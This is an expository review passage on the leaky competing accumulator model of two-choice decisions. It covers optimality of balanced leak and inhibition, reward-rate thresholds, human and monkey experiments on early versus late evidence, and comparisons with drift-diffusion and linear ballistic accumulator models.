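A full simulation gives somewhat different numbers. The sum starts at zero, so at first an accumulator needs a lead of 0.8 to trigger a response, and the required lead falls to 0.43 only as the sum rises. After that, the sum still fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 0.07, and the required lead fluctuates with it. The floor also increases the noise-free decision time in this example, from 0.305 to 0.32 seconds.

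The formula can be considerably off when decisions are fast. At a threshold of 0.25, it predicts 16 percent errors, while the simulations without a floor produced 10 percent. The mean decision time it predicts there is only 0.06 seconds, about as long as the sum takes to settle. For much of the trial, a response therefore requires a larger lead than the formula assumes, which prevents some errors. Checking for a response only every 0.01 seconds has a similar effect.

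Bogacz and colleagues tested the approximation by fitting a drift-diffusion model to one participant's data and simulating an LCA with matching parameters. With leak and inhibition both at 100, the two models produced almost the same errors and decision times. The discrepancy was larger with both at 10. With both at 1, the results differed substantially because most trials reached the threshold before the sum had settled.

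### In what sense is balance optimal?

The balanced model is optimal because the difference between its accumulators tracks the odds that option 1 is correct. If the two options were equally likely at the start, the logarithm of these odds is 2AD/s². In the worked example, each 0.1 added to the difference multiplies the odds by about 3.7. At a difference of 0.43, the odds are 260 to 1, so the model errs on about 0.4 percent of trials.

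Stopping at a fixed lead thus means stopping at fixed odds, as in the sequential probability ratio test, and is optimal for the same reason. If the experimenter fixes the viewing time instead, choosing the leading option minimizes errors. In an unbalanced model, the same lead can represent different odds depending on when the evidence arrived.

In a response-signal task, leak and inhibition only have to be equal for the model to be optimal, so even a race model, with both at zero, is optimal. In a free-response task they must also be large, so that the sum settles quickly and then changes little. Bogacz and colleagues confirmed this in simulations, adjusting the threshold to keep errors at 2 percent. With inhibition fixed at 10, decisions were fastest when leak was also 10. Raising both together brought the decision time closer to the drift-diffusion optimum, and setting both to zero gave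 the slowest decisions.

All of this assumes steady evidence and an unbiased start. If the accumulators start at random levels, some net leak helps in simulations of the difference equation in the 2006 paper for a response-signal task, because the starting advantage then fades. Leak can also help if people commit before the cue, as in Ratcliff's variant. In the 2012 chapter, Bogacz and colleagues simulated that variant with a floor, holding k + β at 6 and the viewing time at 2.5. Errors were lowest when leak exceeded inhibition, because leak kept early noise from triggering a premature decision. Zhang also observes that when the quality of the evidence changes during a trial, it is better to give the more reliable part more weight. Someone who discounts old evidence may therefore be using a strategy that makes sense in a world where evidence goes out of date, even if it makes them less accurate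 with a steady display.

### How close do people come to the best threshold?

Optimality in this sense leaves the threshold open, because a fast, careless observer and a slow, careful one can both be optimal for their own error rates. An experimenter can settle the matter by paying for correct answers within a fixed period. The best threshold is then the one that earns the most per unit of time:

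reward rate = (1 − error rate) / (mean decision time + total delay)

The total delay is the non-decision time plus the wait for the next trial. A very low threshold wastes trials on guesses, and a very high one leaves time for too few trials.

With the evidence from the worked example and a total delay of two seconds, the best bound under the drift-diffusion formulas is a lead of 0.27. With this bound, the observer errs on 3 percent of trials and takes 0.18 seconds per decision. The bound of 0.43 used above is too high, but it lowers earnings by less than 3 percent.

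Bogacz and colleagues derived a curve that all observers who maximise their reward rate should fall on, however hard the task and however good their eyesight. With p for the error rate, it is:

decision time / total delay = 1 / [1/(p ln((1 − p)/p)) + 1/(1 − 2p)]

The curve shows that the best decision time is zero when the error rate is zero, because the task is so easy that no time is needed. It is zero again at an error rate of 50 percent, because looking longer doesn't help and it is best to guess at once. The curve peaks at an error rate of about 17 percent, where the best decision time is 19 percent of the delay.

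Two experiments compared people with this curve. In one, 20 adults judged moving dots for a cent per correct answer, in seven-minute blocks with different delays between trials. In the other, described by Holmes and Cohen, 60 participants judged whether stars filled most of 100 positions on a screen, in four-minute blocks at two levels of difficulty. The experimenters told everyone to earn as much as possible and gave them unpaid practice first. They then estimated decision times by fitting the drift-diffusion model to the reaction times.

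The 30 percent of participants who earned the most came close to the curve. Most of the others were slower and more accurate than they should have been. Part of this result is expected, because participants were ranked by earnings and a good threshold helps raise earnings. Still, the result shows that some people can get near the optimum, and that those who miss it tend to respond too slowly.

Participants may simply dislike making errors, an explanation that fits one person in the dot experiment. In theory, this person's threshold should have been the same whether the wait was two seconds after every trial or half a second plus another 1.5 seconds after errors. The estimated threshold was 0.22 in the first condition and 0.26 in the second, where errors brought a visible penalty.

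Another explanation is that people misjudge the delays. Zacksenhouse, Bogacz and Holmes assumed that people allow for this uncertainty by choosing the threshold with the best worst-case reward rate, and so respond more slowly. According to Holmes and Cohen, this account fitted the data better than one based on a preference for accuracy.

Setting the bound too high also loses fewer rewards than setting it too low. In the example with the two-second delay, a bound 50 percent too high loses about 2 percent of the rewards, while one 50 percent too low loses about 7 percent. Someone unsure of the best bound would do well to set it high.

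Practice seems to matter too, as the review *Of monkeys and men* notes that some participants favoured accuracy at least while the task was unfamiliar. Responding slowly early on may also increase later reward. *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making* reports that rats gave up immediate reward by responding slowly, learned faster as a result, and came close to the highest total reward over the whole learning period. *Tuning the speed-accuracy trade-off to maximize reward rate in multisensory decision-making* (Drugowitsch, DeAngelis and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed data from a more complex task, in which people combined information from several senses, and found near-optimal reward rates.

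These studies concern the threshold. The dot and star experiments estimated decision times with the drift-diffusion model, which assumes a net leak of zero, so they could not test whether people's leak and inhibition are balanced.

### What the floor at zero does to these results

The equations for the sum and the difference are independent only while both accumulators stay above zero. When one reaches zero, further evidence against it can't lower it, and the other accumulator is still subject to its own leak but no longer inhibited.

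How often this happens depends on the threshold. Along the diagonal line, the losing accumulator reaches zero when the winner reaches the settled sum, (I1 + I2)/(k + β). If the threshold is well below that sum, the model usually responds before the floor comes into play. In the 2012 chapter's simulations, the pair with inputs of 4.41 and 3 had a threshold of 0.25 and a settled sum of 0.37, and adding the floor did not change its speed. For the pair with inputs of 2.41 and 1, the threshold and settled sum were both about 0.17, and the floor slowed decisions at the same error rate. The worked example's threshold of 0.4 is high enough for the floor to come into play.

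The floor also stops the lead from growing without limit during a long wait for a cue, so even the balanced model's accuracy levels off. With the worked example's values, it levels off at 99.5 percent, still well above the 96 percent maximum for a net leak of 6 or −6 without a floor.

In *Optimal decision making in neural inhibition models* (2012), van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues challenged the claim of equivalence by showing that a floor at zero, which cuts off negative values, breaks the LCA's match with drift-diffusion. In their simulations, the drift-diffusion model generally performed better than an LCA with a floor. They also found no simple way to translate the LCA's estimated parameters into drift-diffusion parameters. A researcher who fits an LCA with a floor therefore can't assume that the formula for z gives the corresponding bound.

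Their remedy is to give each accumulator some baseline activity, which can then fall before it reaches zero. The LCA then approximates drift-diffusion again. The 2006 analysis had similarly treated zero as a resting level of activity, with negative values meaning that neurons fire more slowly than at rest. The disagreement is therefore partly about what zero represents in the equations.

Even with a baseline, the match holds only if the total input is the same on every trial, because stronger inputs act like a lower threshold.

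The floor can help when there are more than two options. Bogacz and colleagues simulated choices among up to ten directions of motion, with inputs based on recordings from motion-sensitive neurons. With ten directions, the floor shortened decisions by about 25 percent at the same error rate, because it kept the implausible directions from boosting the others.

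## Do real people show the leak and inhibition that the model assumes?

Researchers can't observe leak or inhibition directly, so they infer them from people's choices and reaction times. Accuracy alone is a poor guide because too much leak and too much inhibition can lower it by the same amount. The most informative experiments therefore change the evidence during a trial and check which part of it people follow.

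### The letter task of 2001

Usher and McClelland first applied the model to the two standard kinds of task, response-signal and free-response. According to Gao and colleagues, accuracy in the response-signal experiments rose and then levelled off, as the model predicts when leak and inhibition differ. The model also fitted free-response data, and Bogacz, Usher and colleagues (2012) later wrote that it accounted for the distributions of reaction times. *The time course of perceptual choice* reports that these fits compare favourably with those of other models. Usher and McClelland then devised a new task to find out whether leak or inhibition was stronger in a particular person.

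*Using Time-Varying Evidence to Test Models of Decision Dynamics* (Tsetsos, Gao and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which six people watched a mixed stream of the letters S and H and reported at the end which letter had appeared more often. Most streams had a correct answer, but in some the two letters appeared equally often, with one more common early in the stream and the other more common later. Someone who gives every letter the same weight should choose each answer about half the time on these streams, so a consistent preference for the early or the late letter shows which part of the stream influenced the choice more.

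Two of the six participants favoured the early letter, which in the LCA corresponds to inhibition being stronger than leak. Two favoured the late letter, which corresponds to leak being stronger, and two had little preference, which corresponds to a rough balance between them.

The model also predicts that people whose leak and inhibition are far from balanced will make more mistakes. The participants with stronger preferences were indeed less accurate on the streams that had a correct answer. However, six people are too few to say how close the relationship is, and any habit of neglecting part of the stream, such as losing interest halfway through, would also produce it.

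### How a bound can look like inhibition

In 2008, Roozbeh Kiani, Timothy Hanks and Michael Shadlen proposed a different reason for neglecting late evidence, after an experiment with two rhesus monkeys. The monkeys judged moving dots, and on some trials the experimenters changed the strength of the motion for 200 milliseconds. The later this change came, the less it affected the choice. For trials with completely random motion, the researchers averaged the motion separately for each choice, and the two averages differed most at the beginning of the trial.

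Kiani and colleagues concluded that the monkeys stopped adding up evidence once the total in a drift-diffusion process reached a bound, though they still had to wait for the cue. *Action Planning and the Timescale of Evidence Accumulation* (Tsetsos, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2015) compares this to closing one's eyes after an initial decision.

A bound produces primacy because later evidence is more likely to arrive after the decision, when it can no longer affect the choice. Every piece of evidence counts equally until the total reaches the bound. With the evidence from the worked example and a bound of 0.27, an observer decides after 0.18 seconds on average, and so would usually ignore more than half of a half-second display.

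Kiani and colleagues had compared the bounded model only with a model in which leak exceeds inhibition, which predicts recency. They also thought leak was an unlikely strategy because it discards evidence. Tsetsos and colleagues replied that a bound also discards evidence, and that an LCA in which inhibition exceeds leak predicts primacy. When they analysed simulated random trials in the same way as the monkeys' trials, early evidence had more influence than late evidence in both the bounded model and the inhibition-dominant LCA.

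Older recordings are slightly easier to reconcile with inhibition. In 2005, Alexander Huk and Michael Shadlen reported that a brief pulse of motion strongly changed the activity of neurons in the lateral intraparietal area when it came early in the trial, but had very little effect near the end. They noted that a bound did not explain the weak late effect. Tsetsos and colleagues obtained a similar decline in what they call an informal simulation of the LCA, with inhibition three times as strong as leak.

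A better test requires a result that only one of the two models can produce. Suppose the dots move right for the first half of a trial and then left, equally strongly, for the second half. An observer with a bound is more likely to decide before the reversal in a longer trial, so primacy should increase with trial length, if it changes at all.

The LCA can behave in the opposite way because its accumulators cannot fall below zero. In a short trial, the accumulator for "right" is still strongly inhibiting its rival when the motion reverses, and the cue arrives before the rival can recover. In a long trial, the rival drops to zero well before the reversal and the leader levels off because of its own leak, so the longer first half does not increase the lead. The longer second half then gives the rival time to recover and overtake. The same simulated person therefore shows primacy in short trials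 and recency in long ones, but only when inhibition is moderately stronger than leak. If it is much stronger, the rival doesn't recover in time.

### Ten people and a change in the dots

Tsetsos and colleagues looked for this pattern in ten people. Three of them worked under severe time pressure, with 300 milliseconds to respond after the cue and far more short trials than long ones. These three first did an experiment modelled on the monkey study, and the analysis included roughly 20,000 to 29,000 trials from each. The 200-millisecond pulses changed the share of dots moving together by only 3.2 percentage points, but early pulses had more effect than late ones in all three people.

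Effects this small are hard to measure, so the same three people then saw displays in which only the first half or only the second half contained coherent motion. All three were more accurate when the coherent motion came first. One ignored late motion almost completely, except in the shortest trials. For another, the advantage of early motion shrank as the trials became longer. When the direction reversed halfway through, this person followed the early motion in short trials and favoured the late motion in long ones.

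The other seven people had a full second to respond, and long trials were as common as short ones. On average, their accuracy was 2 percentage points higher with early motion than with late motion, compared with 11 points in the group under time pressure. Two of the seven reliably favored early motion, and four had no reliable preference. The last relied mainly on early motion in short trials and on late motion in long ones, which a bound cannot explain.

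Two of the ten participants showed signs of the pattern that distinguishes the models, and Tsetsos and colleagues call their conclusion tentative. Most of the other participants' choices fit either account. The two accounts are compatible, since a person could have unbalanced leak and inhibition and still stop using the evidence at some point, as the 2015 paper suggests.

Differences in practice and time pressure may explain why the monkeys showed only primacy while the people in the letter task varied. The monkeys were highly practised and had to respond within half a second, often after very short displays, whereas the people had little practice and were not in much of a hurry. Someone who must answer almost immediately needs one accumulator to be clearly ahead at every moment, and stronger inhibition would help by widening the gap between the accumulators.

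But the evidence that time pressure causes primacy is weak. Tsetsos and colleagues compared a group of three people with a separate group of seven, and the groups also differed in their mix of trial lengths and their average amount of practice. Practice matters because earlier work had suggested that it reduces leak. The researchers also ran a small experiment with a 500-millisecond deadline and found no clear difference in primacy between it and the 300-millisecond version. To isolate the effect of the deadline, an experimenter would have to change only the deadline and test the same people both ways.

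### A head start for the better-paid answer

Gao and colleagues studied how a difference in reward, known before the evidence appears, influences choice. In their response-signal experiment with small shifts to the left or right, described earlier, an arrow before each stimulus showed which answer would earn two points instead of one if it was correct. The points were worth money.

To earn the most points, a person should choose the one-point side only when the odds in its favour exceed 2 to 1. With no information about the stimulus, they should always choose the two-point side, which earns an average of one point per trial, compared with 0.75 for guessing evenly. As evidence accumulates, the arrow should matter less. For a single level of difficulty, the ideal bias, measured in standard deviations of the evidence, is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the person's sensitivity. This is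 0.69 at a sensitivity of 1 and 0.23 at a sensitivity of 3.

Four of the five participants adjusted their choices in this way. They preferred the two-point side most strongly at the shortest delays, and this preference shrank as sensitivity grew, then levelled off without disappearing. At long delays it was close to ideal. At the shortest delays, when their answers were unrelated to the stimulus, they still chose the one-point side on some trials, which lost them points. The fifth participant showed little or no response to the arrow.

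Inhibition can explain why the bias lasts. Suppose the arrow gives the accumulator for the better-paid answer a small head start. When inhibition is stronger than leak, this lead grows exponentially. Any random lead that exists at the same moment grows just as fast, so the head start keeps its size relative to that early noise. New noise also arrives during the trial and dilutes the head start at first, but later noise has less time to grow and so adds less and less. In standard deviations of the difference between the accumulators, the bias after a time t is:

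r / √[v + s² (1 − exp(−2|λ|t)) / (2|λ|)]

Here r is the head start, v is the starting variance of the difference between the accumulators, and λ and s are the net leak and the noise, as before. For one participant, Gao and colleagues estimated a net leak of −3.4 per second, a head start of 0.23 and a starting standard deviation (√v) of 0.21, with s set to 1. With these values, the bias falls from 1.1 at the start to 0.53 after a long wait. If the stimulus favoured neither side, the model would choose the better-paid answer on 86 percent of trials at the start, 75 percent after a tenth of a second of accumulation and 70 percent after a long wait.

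Gao and colleagues compared the head start with two other ways the reward might enter the same model. If the reward acted as a continuing input, the bias would fall and then rise again. If it only added a fixed amount at the moment of choice, the growing noise would eventually outweigh it. The participants showed neither pattern. The head-start version fit their choices closely, although for two of the four participants its errors were larger than chance would normally produce.

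Gao and colleagues also tried the drift-diffusion model with a drift rate that varies between trials. The effect of a head start or a fixed offset fades to nothing as noise builds up. A continuing input can produce a lasting bias, but the version with this input fitted all four people less well than the LCA did. Adding a bound tends to make sensitivity level off earlier for easy stimuli than for hard ones, but this pattern did not appear. Gao and colleagues leave open whether another version of drift-diffusion would do better.

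This doesn't prove that inhibition was stronger than leak in these people. Gao and colleagues forced the net leak to be negative when they fitted the model, because studies such as the monkey experiment had found primacy. They acknowledge that a model with stronger leak fits the choices equally well. In that model, leak eventually stops the noise from growing, so a fixed offset at the moment of choice can produce the lasting bias. The estimates of net leak, between −1.6 and −5.1 per second, therefore show how far each person was from balance, but their negative sign is an assumption. Recordings from monkeys in a similar task separately support the head start, because the promised reward affected the neurons' activity when evidence about the motion began to accumulate.

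According to the fitted model, all four people would have earned more by giving the better-paid answer a larger head start, and it is less clear why they didn't. They may have valued being right for its own sake, which would make a two-point answer worth less than twice as much to them as a one-point answer. A larger head start might also take effort or trigger responses before the cue. They also had little incentive to change, since at the longest delay all four were already within 5 percent of the most they could earn. In other versions of the task, some people ignored the rewards, and Gao and colleagues sometimes persuaded them to use the rewards by repeatedly reminding them of the benefits. Instructions therefore affect at least this part of people's behaviour.

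### The same people under different conditions

The 2015 study by Tsetsos and colleagues fitted the LCA to data from six people, including two of the researchers. They judged, without time pressure, whether dots were moving up or down in displays lasting from 0.15 to 4.8 seconds. In one version of the task, a cue before the dots showed which button meant "up" on that trial. In another, the cue came after the dots, so participants couldn't prepare a movement while they watched. In the third, the buttons always kept the same meaning. Three people did all three versions and the others did two, with more than 2,000 trials in each.

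People kept benefiting from extra viewing time for about as long in both versions. Their performance stopped improving after 0.3 to 0.87 seconds (median about 0.45), although they would have made fewer errors by using the whole of the longer displays. Only one person showed a significant difference between versions in the main analysis. In the fitted LCA, which gave a second estimate of the timescale, sensitivity approached its ceiling with a time constant of typically 0.2 seconds. The paper reports no significant differences between versions on this measure. For one person, however, the estimate was 0.17 seconds when the cue came first and 0.31 seconds when it came afterwards, and the 95 percent confidence intervals do not overlap.

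The fitted values of leak and inhibition varied far more. The table gives them per 4-millisecond simulation step, so multiplying by 250 converts them to the per-second scale of the worked example. Each cell lists leak first, then inhibition.

| Person | Cue before the dots | Cue after the dots | Same buttons throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.133, 0.282 | 0.090, 0.126 | 0.084, 0.155 |
| 2 | 0.020, 0.497 | 0.036, 0.019 | 0.011, 0.179 |
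| 3 | 0.028, 0.436 | 0.063, 0.061 | under 0.1, 0.176 |
| 4 | 0.557, 0.270 | 0.123, 0.173 | not tested |
| 5 | 0.006, 0.359 | 0.110, 0.257 | not tested |
| 6 | not tested | 0.002, 0.772 | 0.046, 0.447 |

Inhibition is larger than leak in 12 of the 15 fits, but for persons 2, 3 and 4, which of the two is larger depends on the version of the task. Taken literally, the fits imply that person 2 relied on early evidence when the cue came first and on late evidence when the cue came afterwards.

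There is little reason to take this literally, because the dots moved with the same average strength throughout each trial, so the choices contained hardly any information about whether early or late evidence counted more. Person 3's leak and inhibition are practically equal when the cue comes after the dots. In person 4's fit for the version with the cue first, the model's accuracy did not change with viewing time at all, so no time constant could be calculated. Yet all 15 fits passed the paper's test of agreement with the data. A good fit to this kind of experiment can therefore leave the balance between leak and inhibition almost undetermined.

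The timescale may be partly a personal trait. Tsetsos and colleagues compare it to short-term memory capacity, with an upper limit that differs between people and some room to adapt below it. They cite a 2013 experiment by Ossmy and colleagues in which people gained more from longer viewing when they expected long signals rather than short ones. The task also seems to matter a great deal. Some studies of motion perception found that people combine evidence over several seconds, and one study found that people added evidence almost perfectly over about a second when comparing the rates of separate events.

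Studies in which early and late evidence conflict also disagree about leak. According to *The computations that support simple decision-making*, most found signs of leak, while one found that early evidence kept its influence. That exception is inconclusive because people decided so quickly that even a very leaky process would have retained some of the early evidence.

### Choosing parameters for a simulated person

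Anyone who uses the LCA in place of a human participant has to choose a net leak, and these experiments don't provide a value for people in general. Only 16 people took part in the letter task and the 2012 dot experiments combined, which is enough to show that people differ but far too few to estimate how common each pattern is.

Averaging people's parameters can produce a simulated person who resembles none of them. If one person has a net leak of 6 per second and another has −6, their average is zero. A simulated person with zero net leak makes fewer mistakes than either of them and weighs early and late evidence equally, which neither of them does.

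This matters most if a machine can control when the evidence appears. If the evidence reverses halfway through a trial, the first of these two people will usually follow the later half and the second will usually follow the earlier half. A machine that learned the best timing for one of them would do badly with the other. Researchers would do better to simulate a range of people, with both positive and negative net leaks, than to look for one typical set of values. To choose that range, they would need data from people doing the same task, with the same deadlines and rewards, including trials in which the evidence changes partway through.

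## Does the model predict people's choices better than its rivals?

The LCA has no clear advantage on ordinary two-choice tasks. The drift-diffusion model fits people's choices and reaction times about as well or slightly better, and a race model with neither leak nor inhibition can fit them too. The LCA does better in experiments that vary the evidence for each option separately, where models without competition can predict that people will speed up when they actually slow down.

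### What a fair comparison needs

A model can match typical reaction times and still badly mispredict the rest of the distribution. Ratcliff, Smith and colleagues (2016), in *Diffusion Decision Model*, give an example from a task in which people told letters apart behind flickering random pixels. When they fitted a diffusion model in which only the drift rate changed between conditions, it matched the median reaction times well, but its predictions for the fast and slow ends were off by several hundred milliseconds.

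Researchers compare each model's predictions with whole distributions of response times. For each level of difficulty, they note the times by which 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent of responses have occurred, separately for correct and wrong answers. This is a demanding test because errors tend to be slower than correct responses when the task is hard and people are cautious, but faster when it is easy and people are in a hurry. Ratcliff's variable drift rate produces the slow errors. To produce the fast ones, the modern drift-diffusion model also lets the starting point vary from trial to trial. When a trial starts near the wrong bound, noise can carry the total there quickly.

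Additions like these make a model more flexible, and a flexible model may fit well merely because it could have fitted almost anything. A common correction is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = −2 ln L + M ln N

L is the probability of the data under the fitted model, M is the number of free parameters and N is the number of trials. The model with the lower score is preferred. With 1,000 trials, an extra parameter adds a penalty of 6.9 to the score, so it lowers the total only if it makes the data more than about 32 times as likely.

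Counting parameters is crude, because two models with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in what data they can fit. Teodorescu and Usher prefer to look for an experiment in which two classes of models predict changes in opposite directions across a wide range of parameter values. They draw parameter values at random, plot the outcomes each model can produce, and check where the human data fall.

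Earlier comparisons had found only small differences in fit, because one model, with suitable parameters, can reproduce data generated by another. This mimicry also affects the assumption all these models share, that people decide by adding up evidence. Some strategies that don't add up evidence still produce several of the accepted signs of it, and a model that does add up evidence can fit the resulting choices.

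### A rival without leak, inhibition or moment-to-moment noise

The linear ballistic accumulator (LBA) is a stripped-down descendant of the LCA. Brown and Heathcote (2008), in *The simplest complete model of choice response time*, arrived at it in two steps. Their ballistic accumulator of 2005 had dropped the noise within a trial, and the LBA then dropped leak and inhibition as well. Each option still has its own accumulator, but it rises in a straight line until it reaches the threshold:

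decision time = (threshold − starting point) / speed

All the randomness comes from differences between trials. Before each trial, the model draws each accumulator's starting point from a uniform distribution and its speed from a normal distribution. The accumulator for the correct option has the higher average speed. The table shows three made-up trials with a threshold of 1.

| Trial | Correct option: start, speed | Time to threshold (seconds) | Wrong option: start, speed | Time to threshold (seconds) | Response |
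|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1, 2.0 | 0.45 | 0.3, 1.2 | 0.58 | Correct |
| 2 | 0.1, 2.0 | 0.45 | 0.5, 1.25 | 0.40 | Fast error |
| 3 | 0.1, 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.3, 1.0 | 0.70 | Slow error |

The error in trial 2 is fast because the wrong accumulator starts halfway to the threshold. The error in trial 3 is slow because both accumulators happen to have low speeds. The LBA can therefore produce both fast and slow errors without any noise during the trial.

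Its main practical attraction is that the accumulators do not affect each other, which makes the mathematics easy. The probability density of choosing option 1 at time t is

f1(t) × (1 − F2(t)),

where f1(t) is the density of finishing times for accumulator 1 and F2(t) is the probability that accumulator 2 has already finished. Both have exact formulas, and each further option adds one more factor. The LCA allows no such shortcut, because each accumulator's path depends on the others.

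Brown and Heathcote also report that the LBA typically needs k + 4 parameters to fit k conditions, compared with k + 5 or k + 6 for Ratcliff's diffusion model and k + 6 for the earlier ballistic accumulator. They fitted the LBA to five published datasets and found that it accounted for the shape of the reaction-time distributions, the trade-off between speed and accuracy, and the relative speed of errors.

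The linear ballistic accumulator (LBA) describes such data well without leak, inhibition or momentary noise. People may still have all three, because variation between trials can have the same effect on the data as variation within a trial. With a steady stimulus and standard measurements, the LBA and the LCA mostly explain the same results in different ways.

The leaky competing accumulator and the linear ballistic accumulator (LBA) make different predictions when the evidence changes partway through a trial. An LBA accumulator's path is fixed from the start, so the basic model cannot respond if moving dots reverse direction. Brown and Heathcote accept that this assumption may have to change for such experiments. The assumption would also make the basic LBA a poor simulated person for testing a machine that controls when evidence appears.

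Another worry is that accumulator models may be too flexible. Brown and Heathcote cite a 1993 theorem by Dzhafarov showing that independent accumulators can produce any reasonable set of reaction-time distributions if the modeller may choose any distribution of speeds. The LBA avoids this by assuming a normal distribution, but that assumption then matters a good deal, and Brown and Heathcote chose it largely because it is conventional and convenient. Ratcliff and colleagues argue that the problem affects only deterministic models, which have no noise during the trial, and so does not affect their own.

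The distinction between race models and drift-diffusion models depends partly on how they are described. In *Winner takes all!*, Heathcote and Matzke (2022) treat the diffusion model as a special case of a race, with one accumulator and two thresholds, so that evidence for one option counts against the other.

### Two comparisons by the diffusion modellers

In 2004, Ratcliff and Smith fitted four models to the accuracy and reaction-time distributions from three experiments. The drift-diffusion model and its leaky version (the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck model) combined the evidence into a single total. The other two, an accumulator model and a Poisson counter model, kept a separate total for each option. To make the comparison fair, Ratcliff and Smith let the rate of accumulation, the thresholds and the non-decision time vary between trials in all four models.

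The models often made very similar predictions, but these differed under some conditions. The drift-diffusion model did well, as did its leaky version when the leak was small to moderate. The accumulator model also did well when its thresholds followed a long-tailed distribution, but it could not produce errors that were faster than correct responses.

The result for the leaky version also applies to the LCA, because the difference between the LCA's two accumulators follows the same equation. A small to moderate leak in the single total corresponds to an LCA in which leak is equal to or somewhat stronger than inhibition. Strong recency would therefore be hard to reconcile with these data, but an LCA with roughly equal leak and inhibition is compatible with them. A comparison of this kind can hardly distinguish such an LCA from drift-diffusion.

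*Modeling response signal and response time data* (Ratcliff, 2006) tested the LCA itself. The same people did a two-choice task in both free-response and response-signal forms, and Ratcliff fitted each model to both sets of data at once. This is harder than fitting them separately, because a model's assumptions about a person's evidence in one form can't be unrelated to its assumptions in the other.

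The analysis assumed that some decisions had already reached a threshold when the signal came. For the rest, Ratcliff tried two versions of each model. In one, people used whatever evidence they had accumulated, and in the other they guessed. Both versions of the diffusion model fitted the data well, and better than either version of the LCA, but Ratcliff judged the differences too small to choose decisively between the two models.

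The fits also could not settle whether people use partial evidence or guess when the signal interrupts them. Ratcliff and colleagues later acknowledged that the diffusion model fitted about equally well under either assumption.

The LCA and drift-diffusion are different models. *Optimal decision making in neural inhibition models* shows that the match between them depends on the floor at zero, described earlier, and on whether a person's caution varies from trial to trial. Since most modern fits include some variation in caution, an LCA and a diffusion model with supposedly matching parameters may make somewhat different predictions. Ratcliff's study shows that these differences are hard to detect in a standard two-choice experiment.

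### When a stronger loser slows the winner

Teodorescu and Usher looked for a task that would make the differences easier to see. Eight students watched four grey patches and chose the brightest. Each patch's brightness changed 60 times a second, varying randomly around its own average, so a single glance was unreliable. Each student did about 1,000 trials, with easy and hard displays in random order.

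On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the brightest patch, the target, always averaged 0.40. In the easy display, the other three averaged 0.20 each. In the hard display, one of them rose to 0.30 and the other two fell to 0.15 each, which kept the total at 1. The table shows what happens in five models if each patch's brightness is used directly as input.

| Model | How options compete | Easy display | Hard display | Predicted responses on hard trials |
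|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent race | They don't | Target 0.40, best rival 0.20 | Target 0.40, best rival 0.30 | Faster |
| Normalized race | The model scales inputs to a fixed total | Target 0.40, best rival 0.20 | Target 0.40, best rival 0.30 | Faster |
| Feed-forward inhibition | Each input loses the average of the others | Target 0.20, best rival −0.07 | Target 0.20, best rival 0.07 | Faster |
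| Max-minus-next | The largest total must lead the next largest by a set amount | Target gains on next by 0.20 | Target gains on next by 0.10 | Slower |
| LCA | Totals inhibit each other | Rivals soon fall towards zero | One rival stays active | Slower |

The first three models predict faster responses, as in a race between two independent runners where the target is as fast as before but its rival is faster. The design kept the total brightness constant because otherwise a normalized race would have reduced the target's input on hard trials and predicted slower responses, as the LCA does.

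The LCA makes the right prediction only because its accumulators cannot fall below zero. Without this floor, and with leak and inhibition equal, each accumulator would soon change at a rate equal to its input minus the average of all four inputs. That average is 0.25 in both displays, so the target would rise at a rate of 0.15 in both. The LCA would then predict faster responses, as feed-forward inhibition does. With the floor, the accumulators for the dimmest patches fall to zero and stop inhibiting the others, which leaves the target competing closely with one strong rival.

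The students' average reaction time rose from 1.11 seconds on easy trials to 1.21 on hard ones, and their accuracy fell from 96 to 83 percent. There were only eight students, and the difference in speed only just reached statistical significance, but all eight showed the same pattern.

When Teodorescu and Usher fitted the models to the full data, all five reproduced the general spread and skew of the reaction times. But the two race models and the feed-forward inhibition model still predicted the wrong direction for the slowdown. Because the trials came in random order, assuming that people raise their threshold on hard trials doesn't easily fix a race model's error.

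The slowdown counts against independent accumulation and two forms of competition between inputs, but it doesn't single out the LCA, because the max-minus-next model also predicts it. With only two options, max-minus-next and feed-forward inhibition are both practically the same as drift-diffusion, so distinguishing them requires more options than an ordinary left-or-right dot task offers.

A second study used cues before the display to give some options a head start. In the LCA, a wrong option with a head start inhibits the others from the first moment, which slows the decision. In feed-forward inhibition, only an option's current input affects the others, so a head start lets the wrong option finish sooner on some trials. A third study changed the strength of a wrong option at the beginning of a trial or throughout it. From the three studies, Teodorescu and Usher conclude that options do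 compete, and that the competition probably acts on the accumulated totals rather than the inputs.

Kirkpatrick, Turner and Sederberg approached the question in 2021 with displays that gave both options equal evidence. Such displays have no correct answer, but the experimenters could make the evidence for both options weak or strong. A model that uses only the difference has nothing to go on here. With A at zero, the drift-diffusion model's mean decision time is

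z²/σ²,

which does not depend on the strength of either option. People were faster when both options were stronger. When the evidence was unequal, they became slower as the difference between the options shrank.

A purely relative model with constant noise and bounds fails to explain the results for the equal displays. An independent race model can explain them, but it has trouble explaining the slowdown on the unequal displays. The best-fitting models were between these two, with accumulators that partly depended on one another, as the LCA's do through inhibition.

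The drift-diffusion model can also predict faster decisions between equal displays as they get stronger, even though the drift is zero, if the noise σ grows with stimulus strength. *High-value decisions are made quickly, with no consistent effect on accuracy* (Pirrone, Sala and Evans, 2025) reports that this kind of noise and mutual inhibition both fit data from brightness tasks well. Equal displays therefore rule out the simplest relative model, but they don't distinguish the LCA from a drift-diffusion model with this kind of noise.

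People sometimes press a second key shortly after the first, a behaviour that most experimenters ignore. Models with mutual inhibition between accumulators could account for these double responses together with the ordinary choices and reaction times, while drift-diffusion and other models with feed-forward inhibition did poorly. But *"Reliable organisms from unreliable components" revisited*, a 2023 paper by a diffusion modeller, lists some studies that found mutual inhibition fits better and others that found independent accumulators give a good account of behaviour and even of neural activity.

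### Are choices between good options less accurate?

The LCA explains the speed advantage of strong pairs by their higher total activity. The same advantage appears in choices based on preference. People generally choose faster between two appealing snacks than between two unappealing ones. Researchers call the sum of the two options' values the overall value, and they have mainly disagreed about how it affects accuracy, meaning how often people pick the more valuable option.

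Accuracy should rise if people choose faster because high value helps them process information, but fall if high value makes them less careful or adds noise. An LCA with a fixed threshold also predicts lower accuracy, as explained earlier.

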